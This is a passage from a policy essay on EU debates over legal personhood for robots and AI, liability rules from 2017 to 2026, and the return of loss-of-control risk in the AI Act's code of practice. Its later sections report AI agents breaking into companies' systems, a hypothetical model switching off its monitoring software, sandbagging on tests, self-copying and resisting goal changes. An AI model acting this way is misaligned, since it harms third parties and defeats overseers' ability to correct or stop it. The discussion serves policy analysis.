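Supporters of electronic persons answered that legal personality comes in parts. A company, for example, can go to court but can't marry or vote. Turner, an English barrister whose book *Robot Rules* came out in 2019, described personality as a bundle of rights and obligations and a fiction that a society uses for its own purposes. Giving it to an AI would not mean treating the AI as human. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, made the same point to Delcker, saying that the status would not allow one robot to marry another.

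In 2017, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known academic case against electronic persons. But they accepted that lawmakers can grant any combination of rights and duties to almost anything. New Zealand, for example, had given legal personality to a river, largely so that nobody could own it.

It would be hard to limit the rights that came with electronic personhood. Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, called this the "humanization trap", although he was sympathetic to giving machines some status. Western law presumes that a person has general legal capacity, so anyone who wants to withhold a particular right has to justify it. Once robots were persons, legislators would have to explain why robots should not have workers' protections or constitutional rights.

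The history of American companies suggests that he had a point. Turner cites two decisions in which the US Supreme Court extended free speech and religious protections to companies, long after lawmakers had created companies for business. The comparison is imperfect because judges granted those rights largely for the sake of the people who had formed the companies, and a robot has no members.

Schirmer proposed *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, which already exists in German law. A company that is not yet fully registered, for example, can sign a sales contract or hire staff, because it needs to, but it cannot do anything that requires registration. An entity with partial legal capacity starts with no powers and receives only those that somebody can justify. Schirmer thought that autonomous systems were at present "sophisticated servants", which act on their own but on someone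 else's behalf, and that their powers should match that role. A trading program could make a contract for its owner without gaining unrelated rights, such as a right to holidays.

The objection about human rights therefore works against full personality but not against a partial status of this kind. The same is true of the European Group on Ethics' view that no machine is morally autonomous. Andrea Bertolini, who had spoken at the committee's hearing in April 2016 and whom Delvaux named as a supporter of electronic persons, later addressed two separate questions with Episcopo in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022). The first was whether robots are by nature the sort of thing that must count as a legal subject, and Bertolini and Episcopo answered that nothing about existing robots requires it. The second was whether a narrow status for a particular class of robots would be useful, for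 instance to keep a sum of money separate from its owner's other property. They thought it sometimes might be. Answering yes to the second question implies nothing about a robot's feelings or moral worth.

Some scholars did not rule out that machines might have moral claims in the future. Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010), in *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, would consider full personality only for machines that had developed self-consciousness and could reflect on their actions as their own. Bryson and her co-authors replied, in effect, that nobody is obliged to build a machine with moral claims, and that a government could forbid building such machines or limit it to a very small scale.

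### Who would stand behind the robot?

The second model was the company, but the signatories argued that a company has people who represent and direct it, and a robot does not. The Economic and Social Committee had made a similar argument in May 2017.

If a neighbour sues an electronic person, somebody has to receive the claim, hire a lawyer and decide whether to settle. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant used the example of Ecuador, whose constitution gives rights to nature. An ecosystem can't go to court, so these rights would be worthless if the constitution didn't also allow anyone to sue for it. In 2011 private citizens used this rule to stop a provincial government from widening a road that was damaging an important watershed.

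The example also suggests a reply, since the law can appoint a representative for an entity that has no natural one. Koops and colleagues mentioned that legal systems already treat ships and funds as persons for some purposes, even though a ship, like a robot, cannot instruct a lawyer. An electronic person could also have a human representative, and Delvaux told Delcker that she wanted a human behind the machine.

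Nevejans could then return to her dilemma and ask why the victim shouldn't just sue the human. But someone who speaks for a fund shouldn't necessarily have to pay out of their own pocket. The manager of a pension fund, for example, signs its contracts but doesn't personally owe the pensions.

The signatories faced the same dilemma with the third model, the trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. According to UP' Magazine's text of the letter, they objected that trusts are extremely complex, require specialised skills, would not solve the problem of liability, and would still need a human trustee as a last resort. They rejected the company model because a robot has no human behind it, but rejected the trust model partly because it would need one. A trustee ought to reassure anyone who worries that nobody will answer for a robot. The signatories' better objection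 is that a trust does not settle who pays when the damage exceeds the money it holds.

A third possibility is a company with no people behind it. Turner cites the American law professor Shawn Bayern, who argued that in some US states a limited liability company could permanently have no members and own an autonomous system. The system would then have something close to legal personality without any new law. If Bayern is right, the signatories were wrong to think that a company always has people behind it, though they might well have seen his example as further proof of the danger.

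In Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood*, the law blogger Konstantinos Amoiridis suggested a largely symbolic status for robots that would combine the responsibilities of a robot's producer, user and others. A register would list all of them, so that the people behind the robot stayed identifiable. But he also wanted compensation to come only from the money that robots earn, so a victim would get nothing if the robot had earned nothing.

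### Who would pay?

The opponents' strongest argument was about financial liability. Nevejans told Delcker that with legal personhood, "we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Sharkey called the Parliament's position a "slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Genethique had raised a similar objection to the compensation fund in February 2017, because it thought the fund would free makers, owners and users of responsibility.

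Bryson and her co-authors' main example of how this might happen is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors turned to the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no legal way to make the states pay, because the creditors' contracts were with the council. A manufacturer could put an electronic person between itself and its victims in the same way.

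Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable, but they rarely do. They would have no precedents for doing this with a new kind of legal person, and a lack of precedent was one of the creditors' difficulties in the tin case. If a robot had been running for years without instructions from anyone, there might also be nobody for the court to hold liable.

Teubner (2018), a retired professor of private law in Frankfurt, answered this in *Digital Personhood?* He proposed giving software agents limited legal personality so that their misbehaviour could count as a breach of duty for which the company using them would be liable. If a care company had been running the robot that moved the heater and started the fire, the neighbour would get nothing under ordinary fault rules, because no human did anything wrong. But Teubner's rule would treat the robot's own act as the wrong, and the company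 would owe the full 190,000 euros.

Teubner offered different solutions for cases where it is hard to say who acted. When people and software work closely together, as they might in a trading firm, he would treat the whole group as one party. When many programs interact and nobody can find the cause of the damage, he would have the law define a "risk pool" whose members pay collectively. The pool looks more like a compensation fund than an electronic person, and a legislator could set one up without calling anything a person.

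In Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018), Delvaux described electronic personality as a way to raise a fund for victims where a robot's autonomy meant that nobody else was liable. Under her proposal, victims would receive some compensation, and manufacturers would not escape any liability they would otherwise have had. This is a better proposal than the one the Parliament adopted, since paragraph 59(f) refers to "any damage" and has no such limit. She also acknowledged the objection that companies might take bigger risks.

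Electronic persons would also be hard to punish. A driver who cannot afford to pay damages may still go to prison, or at least have to apologise. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued that nothing comparable would work on a robot whose account was empty, and that money can leave an account as easily as it enters. Koops and colleagues had suggested making the machine liable under private law and a human or an organisation criminally liable for the same harm. That would deal with an owner who deliberately sent out a dangerous robot, but it would do less about ordinary carelessness, most of which is not a crime.

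Koops and colleagues also explained where the machine's money might come from. It could keep a small commission on each transaction and probably take out insurance as well. The insurance would matter more, because the machine might make a mistake before it had saved enough to pay for it. A purchasing program that earned 50 cents per order would need 10,000 orders to cover one 5,000-euro mistake.

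They did not think any of this was necessary in 2010. Their plan had three stages: stretch existing law for as long as possible, then consider limited personality with strict liability, and consider full personality only if machines became self-conscious. The test for the middle stage was whether it worked better than other legal solutions. Nevejans could have accepted that test, but she thought insurance would always work better.

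She was probably right about accidents. If insurance is compulsory and the manufacturer or operator is liable, an electronic person adds little, and it does harm if it replaces the human defendant. Defenders of electronic persons often pointed to companies, whose owners also escape most of their firms' debts. Turner quotes a British judge, Lord Sumption, who called separate personality "the whole foundation of English company and insolvency law". But the success of companies does not show that every new form of limited liability is justified. Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, also objected that those who took companies as their model overlooked the problems companies had caused.

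The case for some legal status is stronger in contract law. Koops and colleagues imagined a program that, because of a bug, buys a camera outside its set price range. If the program is just a tool, its user may have to pay for whatever it buys, and that risk could deter people from using helpful software. If the program counts as an agent, a court can ask whether it exceeded its authority, as with an employee. Teubner and Schirmer both had this use of legal status in mind, and it requires neither a fund nor a robot that can be sued. The open letter concentrated on liability for damage and did not address this use.

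### Who controls the machine?

Hardly anyone in the dispute addressed the question in recital I. Legal status determines whom a victim can sue and who can sign a contract, but it does not give anyone the ability to stop a machine. A court could order an electronic person to stop, but if the machine did not comply, a human would still have to switch it off.

The signatories' point about companies also bears on control, though they used it to argue about liability. Directors can change what a company does, so a robot that really has nobody to direct it poses a problem of control as well as of finding a defendant. Bryson and her co-authors noticed this when they described robots that violate people's rights with no human instructing them, but their concern was that the victims would have no remedy. They set aside Musk's warnings of an existential risk, adding that if the warnings had any truth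 in them, the law should favour humans much more strongly than they had proposed.

Supporters of a limited status faced their own difficulty, because the programs that qualified would be the ones people were least able to control. This follows from Teubner's definition, under which a program is autonomous in the legal sense when it pursues its own goals and makes decisions that nobody can predict. Koops and colleagues cited a related warning from the American writer Curtis Karnow that programs which move between computers and change form may be hard to identify. If the law made such a program liable instead of its user, the victim might be unable to find the only liable party.

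A very capable machine could use its own money to escape control, which would be a strong argument against electronic persons for anyone who took recital I seriously. The argument also applies to Schirmer's partial capacity, depending on which powers legislators add. He seems to have been aware that the future was uncertain, and he recommended driving *auf Sicht*, slowly enough to react to whatever comes into view. This is good advice as long as people can still intervene.

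## What became of the liability and personhood proposals, 2018 to 2026

None of the six options in paragraph 59 of the 2017 resolution has become EU law in the form the Parliament suggested. The EU has rewritten its rules on defective products, which makes it easier for someone injured by a robot or software to get compensation from the manufacturer. A Commission expert group concluded in 2019 that there was no need to create electronic persons, and the Parliament agreed in 2020. Scholars have since revived the idea for software agents, and some American states have ruled it out by law.

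| Request in 2017 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | No general EU requirement for robots or AI |
| Compensation fund, with limited liability for those who pay in | No EU fund and no such limit |
| Register of advanced robots | None; the AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, which is for oversight and not compensation |
| European agency for robotics and AI | None; an AI Office within the Commission does some of the work |
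| Strict liability | Manufacturers are liable for defective software as well as defective machines; no EU rule for those who operate AI |
| Access to source code and data after an accident | Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence |
| Electronic person | The Commission never proposed it |

### The experts' case against legal personality

The Commission asked an independent group of 16 experts whether liability law was adequate for AI. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, 2019) found that national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but that claims involving complex or self-learning systems could be too hard to prove. The experts saw no need for electronic persons. They argued that harm caused by even a fully autonomous machine can generally be traced to a risk that some person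 or company is responsible for, and that where it can't, lawmakers should give people new duties rather than create a new kind of legal person.

They also raised the familiar problem that victims could collect only what the machine owned. After a bad accident, victims would sue whoever profited from the machine, which the group called "piercing the electronic veil".

The group's example is a driverless car that is itself liable for accidents. If the car has too little money or insurance, its victims are not fully compensated or look for a human to sue. If it has enough to pay what they would get under existing law, its legal personality is "a mere formality". This argument overlooks the convenience of a single defendant, but the group proposed a simpler remedy for that problem. If several firms jointly supply a system and the victim can show that one of its parts caused the damage, but not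 which part, all the firms should be liable and divide the cost among themselves.

The experts dealt only with liability. They took no position on whether an AI could sit on a company's board, and they said little about contracts.

The group's alternative was to make the operator, whoever controls the risk and benefits from the machine, strictly liable. For a driverless car, that could be the owner who sends it to the shops or the company that keeps updating its maps and software, whichever has more control. Delvaux's draft would have reduced human responsibility as a robot became more autonomous, whereas the group's rule would shift much of the responsibility from the owner to the company that maintains the software.

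Strict liability for operators would apply mainly to heavy or fast machines in public places, such as delivery robots, and not usually to household appliances. For other machines, the group wanted a firm to be liable for an autonomous system that replaced an employee as it would be for the employee, much as Nevejans had proposed. Once machines outperformed people at a task, courts would compare them with other available machines rather than with people. A hospital could then be liable if its diagnostic program missed a tumour that most doctors would also have missed.

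The group was cautious about compulsory insurance, which it thought best suited to frequent or severe harm that operators could not pay for themselves. Insurers may refuse to cover a technology with no accident record, and a duty to insure would then keep it off the market. In the group's view, a fund should pay only when a machine is uninsured or nobody can identify it.

### The Parliament's position in October 2020

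Axel Voss, who in 2016 had proposed cutting the dangers from recital I, was the rapporteur for the European Parliament's next resolution on the subject, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). It passed on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. In it, the Parliament stated that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Its reasoning, close to the experts', was that harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. Members no longer wanted the Commission to study the idea.

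This time the Parliament attached a complete draft law. It asked for a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. The draft covered software without a body, which the 2017 definition of a smart robot had left out, and divided AI systems into two classes.

| | High-risk systems on an official list | All other systems |
|---|---|---|
| When the operator is liable | Whenever the system causes harm | When at fault, but the court presumes fault |
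| How the operator can avoid paying | By proving force majeure | Also by proving due care: a suitable system, monitoring and regular updates |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Maximum compensation | €2 million for death or injury, €1 million for property and some other losses | Whatever national law allows |

Operators could not escape liability in either class by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously. At least for listed systems, this closed the gap that had led Delvaux to the idea of electronic persons, because a human or a company would always owe compensation.

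The weak point of the Parliament's proposal is its list of high-risk systems. Episcopo, in a critique of the 2019 expert report, thought a similar split between high and low risk could create legal uncertainty. The Parliament proposed reviewing its list at least every six months. A system not yet assessed would be subject to strict liability if it repeatedly caused serious harm, though that would not help its first victim.

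The caps were also low for a large accident, because everyone hurt in a single operation of the system had to share one cap. If a delivery robot drove into a bus queue and injured ten people, each with losses of €500,000, the €2 million cap would give each person €200,000. For disasters with damages well above the maximum, the Parliament suggested temporary national funds, but it opposed a publicly funded scheme at EU level.

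### The AI liability directive and why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission responded in September 2022 by proposing a new version of the product liability directive and a *Directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* (2022), usually called the AI liability directive. The AI liability directive offered much less than the Parliament had requested. It did not impose strict liability and, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* shows, covered only claims outside contracts in which the victim alleges fault.

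Its main measure was a presumption of causality, explained in the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022). If a victim showed that someone had broken a relevant duty and that the AI's performance had probably led to the harm, the court could presume that the breach had caused the damage unless the defendant proved otherwise. For example, if a delivery company flew a drone in winds above the limit in the instructions and it fell on a cyclist, the cyclist would have to prove that the company ignored the limit, but not how the wind affected the drone's software. Courts could also order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

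The proposal would have done little for the neighbour in the care robot example, because nobody in that case broke a duty.

Work on the proposal stopped until the AI Act was finished. In July 2024 the Commission sent an updated text that increased the responsibility of companies deploying AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. That September, a study for the Legal Affairs Committee recommended extending the rules to general-purpose AI and turning them into a regulation on software liability, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement".

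The announcement came just after the AI summit in Paris, where the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation. American pressure may have influenced the decision, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit. Later events support the official reason. In May the Parliament's Internal Market Committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*). In October 2026 the commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026). None of this shows what was said in private. Tiemo Wölken, a German Socialist, went to court to obtain the Commission's documents on the withdrawal (Kroet, *EU Commission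 confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave the further reason that member states would have applied the directive "in different ways". That is a fair objection to a directive, but the Parliament had asked for a regulation in 2020 partly to avoid this problem. The law firm Reed Smith saw little to regret because it expected ordinary civil law and the new product liability directive to be enough.

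The withdrawal became official in October 2025. Two months later the Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge it in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

### The new product liability directive

The Commission's other proposal became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853. It replaces the 1985 directive for products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. A victim must still show that the product was defective, but the directive changes what counts as a product, how long the manufacturer remains responsible and how much the victim must prove.

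Software now counts as a product, whether or not it is built into a machine. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise while the product is under its control, for example because it failed to supply a security update. These rules are the EU's most direct response to Delvaux's concern in 2016 about robots that change after they leave the factory.

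The rules on proof are more generous to victims (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). A court may presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence, the victim only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

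Member states have to write all this into national law by 9 December 2026, and most were late preparing. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another 12 had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress, including Spain and Portugal. Some of the 12 have made progress since. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee approved a bill on 19 November, but the new rules would not apply until 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Missing the deadline matters to victims because they normally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into law.

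### The care robot under the new rules

Suppose a family buys a care robot on 10 December 2026 in a country that has implemented the 2024 Product Liability Directive on time. Two years later, the robot moves a heater and starts a fire that costs a neighbour 190,000 euros. Under the 1985 directive, the neighbour would have received nothing.

The neighbour can now ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the robot's records in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If it cooperates but the records don't show why the robot moved the heater, the neighbour can argue that a defect is likely, which seems easy to show because the robot put the heater next to curtains. If the defect is in software the manufacturer still controls, the manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

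In most of the countries that have decided the matter, a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland's draft law does not allow this defence. A manufacturer would find it hard to use for a learning robot in 2026, because Delvaux had warned in 2016 that such machines would behave unpredictably.

If the claim succeeds, the manufacturer owes up to 190,000 euros, depending on whether national law lets victims recover for pain and suffering. If pain and suffering made up 60,000 euros of the injury claim and national law excluded it, the neighbour would receive 130,000 euros.

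The robot's own 25,000-euro fund plays no part in this, and making the robot a legal person would add nothing. But the neighbour is less secure than under paragraph 27 of Delvaux's draft, which would not have required a defect. The directive also doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance, so a judgment against a bankrupt company may be worth very little. The compulsory insurance that the Parliament wanted the Commission to consider would have helped.

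### Harm from software agents

By 2026 the typical hard case had shifted from a robot in somebody's home to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, described how incidents involving these agents had revived the argument over liability. In some of them, agents under test had reportedly got into outside organisations' systems.

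The new directive covers such cases poorly. Suppose an agent that a developer is testing breaks into a small company's online shop, which loses 80,000 euros in sales. The shop could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons, and only for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted private data. The directive also would not apply because the agent was not yet on the market. The shop would have to sue under national law and prove the developer's fault. The withdrawn AI liability directive might have helped, because once the shop had shown that the developer broke a safety duty, it could more easily have linked that breach to its loss.

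In the Parliament's debate on 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the Swedish centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. But Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on that act, told Soares's publication that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, which is correct because fines go to the authorities.

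With AI agents that buy and sell, the question of who bears financial losses arises more directly. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the new directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for financial losses, and JPMorgan makes the client bear its AI agent's losses. Koops and colleagues had worried in 2010 that people would avoid useful software if they had to pay for its mistakes. JPMorgan's terms put that risk on the client without having to settle the agent's legal status.

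### Personhood for AI agents

In the United States, Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah's Legal Personhood Amendments of 2024 forbid public bodies to grant or recognise it for AI, animals, plants or bodies of water. A 2025 Ohio bill, House Bill 469, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, barring them from owning property, running companies or marrying, and making humans responsible for the harm they cause. A Missouri bill called the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act had similar aims.

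The Ohio bill's extra provisions would help prevent an arrangement Shawn Bayern described, in which a company with no members owns an AI. A ban on AI personhood alone might not prevent this, because the company would be the legal person, but a ban on AI running companies would make it much harder.

Pope Leo XIV objected to personhood on moral grounds, telling AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. The European Group on Ethics had argued in 2018 that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The Pope's point is more practical. People who can blame a machine may stop asking who built it and who switched it on, and a legislator can accept this concern without a theory of moral autonomy.

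Supporters of a limited status now have a better case than they had in 2018. The signatories of that year's open letter could argue that the Parliament overestimated robots, but by 2026 agents were carrying out long tasks and breaking into real companies. An agent may also keep running after its owner disappears or goes bankrupt, or on servers whose operator nobody can identify. The 2019 experts assumed that a responsible person could generally be found, but that assumption is less safe for software that anyone can copy.

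Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign as its problems require, without settling whether an AI is conscious. Maritime law shows how this might work, since a court can seize a ship to pay a debt even if the owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize money from an AI agent's account, though this would not help the victim if the account was empty.

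Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) would give AI agents legal duties without necessarily giving them rights. In *Law-Following AI*, they argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, and that the law should therefore treat agents as capable of breaking it. One fault of Delvaux's clause was that it mainly concerned compensation after damage, whereas these duties are meant to shape what the agent does beforehand. Their success depends on whether developers can build agents that reliably obey the law, which no statute can guarantee.

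In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein connect personhood with the danger in recital I, which neither Delvaux nor the Parliament had done. They consider a future in which capable AI systems have goals that conflict with human ones. If people can switch such a system off or take its property at any time, it has little to lose by attacking first. They would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI that could gain more by trading with people than by fighting them would have a reason to keep the peace, much as countries that trade heavily with each other have more to lose from a war.

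This reverses the usual worry that a machine with its own money would be harder to control. Both arguments could be right at different times, because trade gives an AI a reason to cooperate only while people have something it wants and can still enforce a contract. The property it gains in the meantime could help it do without them. Salib and Goldstein's case is strongest if systems with conflicting goals are going to exist regardless of the law. If developers can avoid building them, as Bryson and her co-authors had urged for machines with moral claims, that is safer. A legislature that granted property rights by mistake would have to take them back from systems able to resist.

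## How loss of control returned to EU texts, 2018 to 2026

Loss of control, the danger that the Legal Affairs Committee cut from Delvaux's text in January 2017, is back in EU rules. Since August 2025, EU law has required the companies behind the most capable AI models to assess the serious risks their models pose. A code of practice for meeting that requirement lists loss of control as a risk they must always consider. Earlier, in December 2018, the Commission's expert group on AI had included a warning about self-improving general AI in its draft ethics guidelines, but it removed most of the warning four months later.

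### The expert group's draft of December 2018

The *Draft Ethics Guidelines* came from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), whose members included Catelijne Muller of the Economic and Social Committee. The draft's list of critical concerns ends with a section on "potential longer-term concerns". The members could not agree on this section and said so in the text, calling it "highly controversial" and asking the public for its views.

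The members accepted that all existing AI worked only in particular domains and needed skilled people to set its targets. They thought the worst scenarios might be very unlikely but could do very great harm, so they recommended keeping them in view and spending money to reduce the uncertainty.

Footnotes describe three examples. Conscious AI might suffer in large numbers, and AI that formed its own moral judgements might make it harder to keep responsibility with humans. The third example, the closest to recital I of Delvaux's draft, is a general AI that builds a more powerful successor without supervision, which then builds another. The group warned that such a system might lose its alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing guarantees that goals survive repeated redesign. For illustration, if each generation had a 99 per cent chance of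 passing on the original aims intact, the chance that they survived 100 generations would be about 37 per cent.

The group's argument was better than Delvaux's in one respect, because she had not explained why people might lose control of a cleverer machine. But it was much less urgent. She had written of "a few decades", while the group placed its examples in "the very distant future".

### What the final version kept

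The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) page. The group released its final guidelines on 8 April. They keep a short passage on longer-term concerns, in which the group recommends regular assessments because the possible impact is so high, but omit the account of how a self-improving system might lose its makers' values. General AI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness appear only in a footnote, as concerns that some members took seriously and many others considered unrealistic.

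Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the section had "disappeared completely", which is a slight exaggeration. They also reported that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had argued for the section, conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them.

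Olle Häggström, who had spoken at the Legal Affairs Committee's hearing in April 2016, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he and Metzinger had worked together on some text for the guidelines, none of which made it into the final version. He did not specify which passages.

Metzinger also lost an argument about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had drawn up a list that included scoring citizens and research on autonomous weapons. Klöver and Fanta reported that company representatives pressed the group to remove the term. Among the group's 52 members, they counted 26 people from industry and its lobbying associations and only four experts in ethics. In slides for a talk at the European Parliament that March, Metzinger (2019) complained that there were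 "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". He also quoted the European Group on Ethics' warning against letting industry dominate the debate.

The loss of the long-term section is harder to blame on industry, because the two members reported as threatening to resign over the section were academics, although Floridi had recently wanted to serve on Google's ethics board. Researchers who worry about biased algorithms or surveillance often see talk of superintelligence as a distraction from those problems, and the Economic and Social Committee had made a mild version of that complaint in 2017. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger said the guidelines were a compromise he was not proud of, but he still thought they were the best in the world.

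This broadly repeated what happened in 2016 and 2017. A draft described a danger from superhuman AI, colleagues objected, and the final text kept part of the passage without the explanation. This time, however, the expert group argued publicly and told readers that its members disagreed, whereas the Parliament's committee left no record of its reasons. The part the group kept also includes a recommendation, while the sentence in the resolution the Parliament adopted in February 2017 is not tied to one.

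### Human control in the Parliament's texts of 2020 and 2022

On 20 October 2020, the day it abandoned the idea of electronic persons, the Parliament also adopted a resolution on the ethics of AI, by 559 votes to 44 with 88 abstentions. Like the liability resolution, it was a formal request to the Commission with a draft regulation attached. The rapporteur was Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist.

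Under that draft, people would have full oversight of high-risk AI at any time and could regain full control when needed, including by altering or halting the technology. They should disable any self-learning function that became dangerous. Paragraph 3 of the 2017 resolution had only demanded that humans have control, so the Parliament was now a little more specific about what to do when they had lost it. Its reasons were ethics, safety and fundamental rights, not the possibility that AI might surpass its makers.

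The Parliament adopted its next long text on the subject, the report on AI in a digital age, on 3 May 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its rapporteur was Axel Voss, who in 2016 had proposed deleting the mention of dangers from recital I. Members were mainly concerned that Europe had fallen behind other powers, and they wanted public debate to focus on AI's potential to complement humans.

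### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by use, so a program that ranks job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model that can do both jobs, and thousands of others, did not fit these categories because it has no single use. The member states added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, and the Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models. The negotiators agreed on binding rules in December, with the heaviest duties for models that pose a "systemic risk".

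The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A computing cluster that performs a billion billion calculations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

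This threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's intelligence. It is simple to check, but a company that finds a way to train with less computation could build a very capable model below it, so the Commission may also designate models itself. Unlike the Parliament's 2017 definition of a smart robot, the Act covers programs without a body.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page, which reproduces the official text, lists the dangers. They include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might do something other than what people want and that they might be unable to correct it. The recital also lists models that copy themselves or train other models. It does not mention humanity's survival or AI that surpasses people. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that could affect an entire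 city, field of activity or community, whereas Delvaux had written about the whole human species.

### What a company has to do about loss of control

Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives the details that the article omits. Independent experts wrote its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

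Companies must assess four risks whatever the model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They may also identify further risks. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company that has signed the code must then take the following steps.

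1. Write a framework that explains how it will manage the risks. It must complete this within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has such a model, and at least two weeks before release.
2. Develop scenarios in which people lose control of the model.
3. Test the model, including with open-ended tests that might turn up unexpected behaviour, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
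4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, using measurable levels of capability and a safety margin.
5. If it is not, hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, add safeguards, and go through the assessment again.
6. Send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report before release that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail.
7. Keep monitoring the model after release, give independent evaluators access to it, and report serious incidents. If a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of secure storage, the company has five days.

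In a hypothetical example of the fourth step, a developer decides not to release any model that switches off its monitoring software in 10 per cent of tests. Because tests can miss what a model can do, the developer adds a safety margin by setting the working limit at 5 per cent. The first version succeeds in 4 per cent of tests and goes on sale. The second succeeds in 6 per cent, so the developer has to add safeguards and test again.

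The weak point is that the developer chose the 10 per cent limit itself, and a company racing its competitors has an obvious reason to choose a generous one. The code requires a justification, which the AI Office can challenge, but no EU text sets a maximum acceptable risk of losing control.

The code defines deception to include a model detecting a test and deliberately doing badly in it, which would make the 4 per cent meaningless. It also lists possible sources of risk, including a model's ability to evade human oversight, improve or copy itself and automate AI research, and a tendency to seek power or resist changes to its goals. Its definition of insider threats covers AI models as well as disgruntled employees. These passages explain how control might fail in much more detail than the footnote the expert group deleted in 2019.

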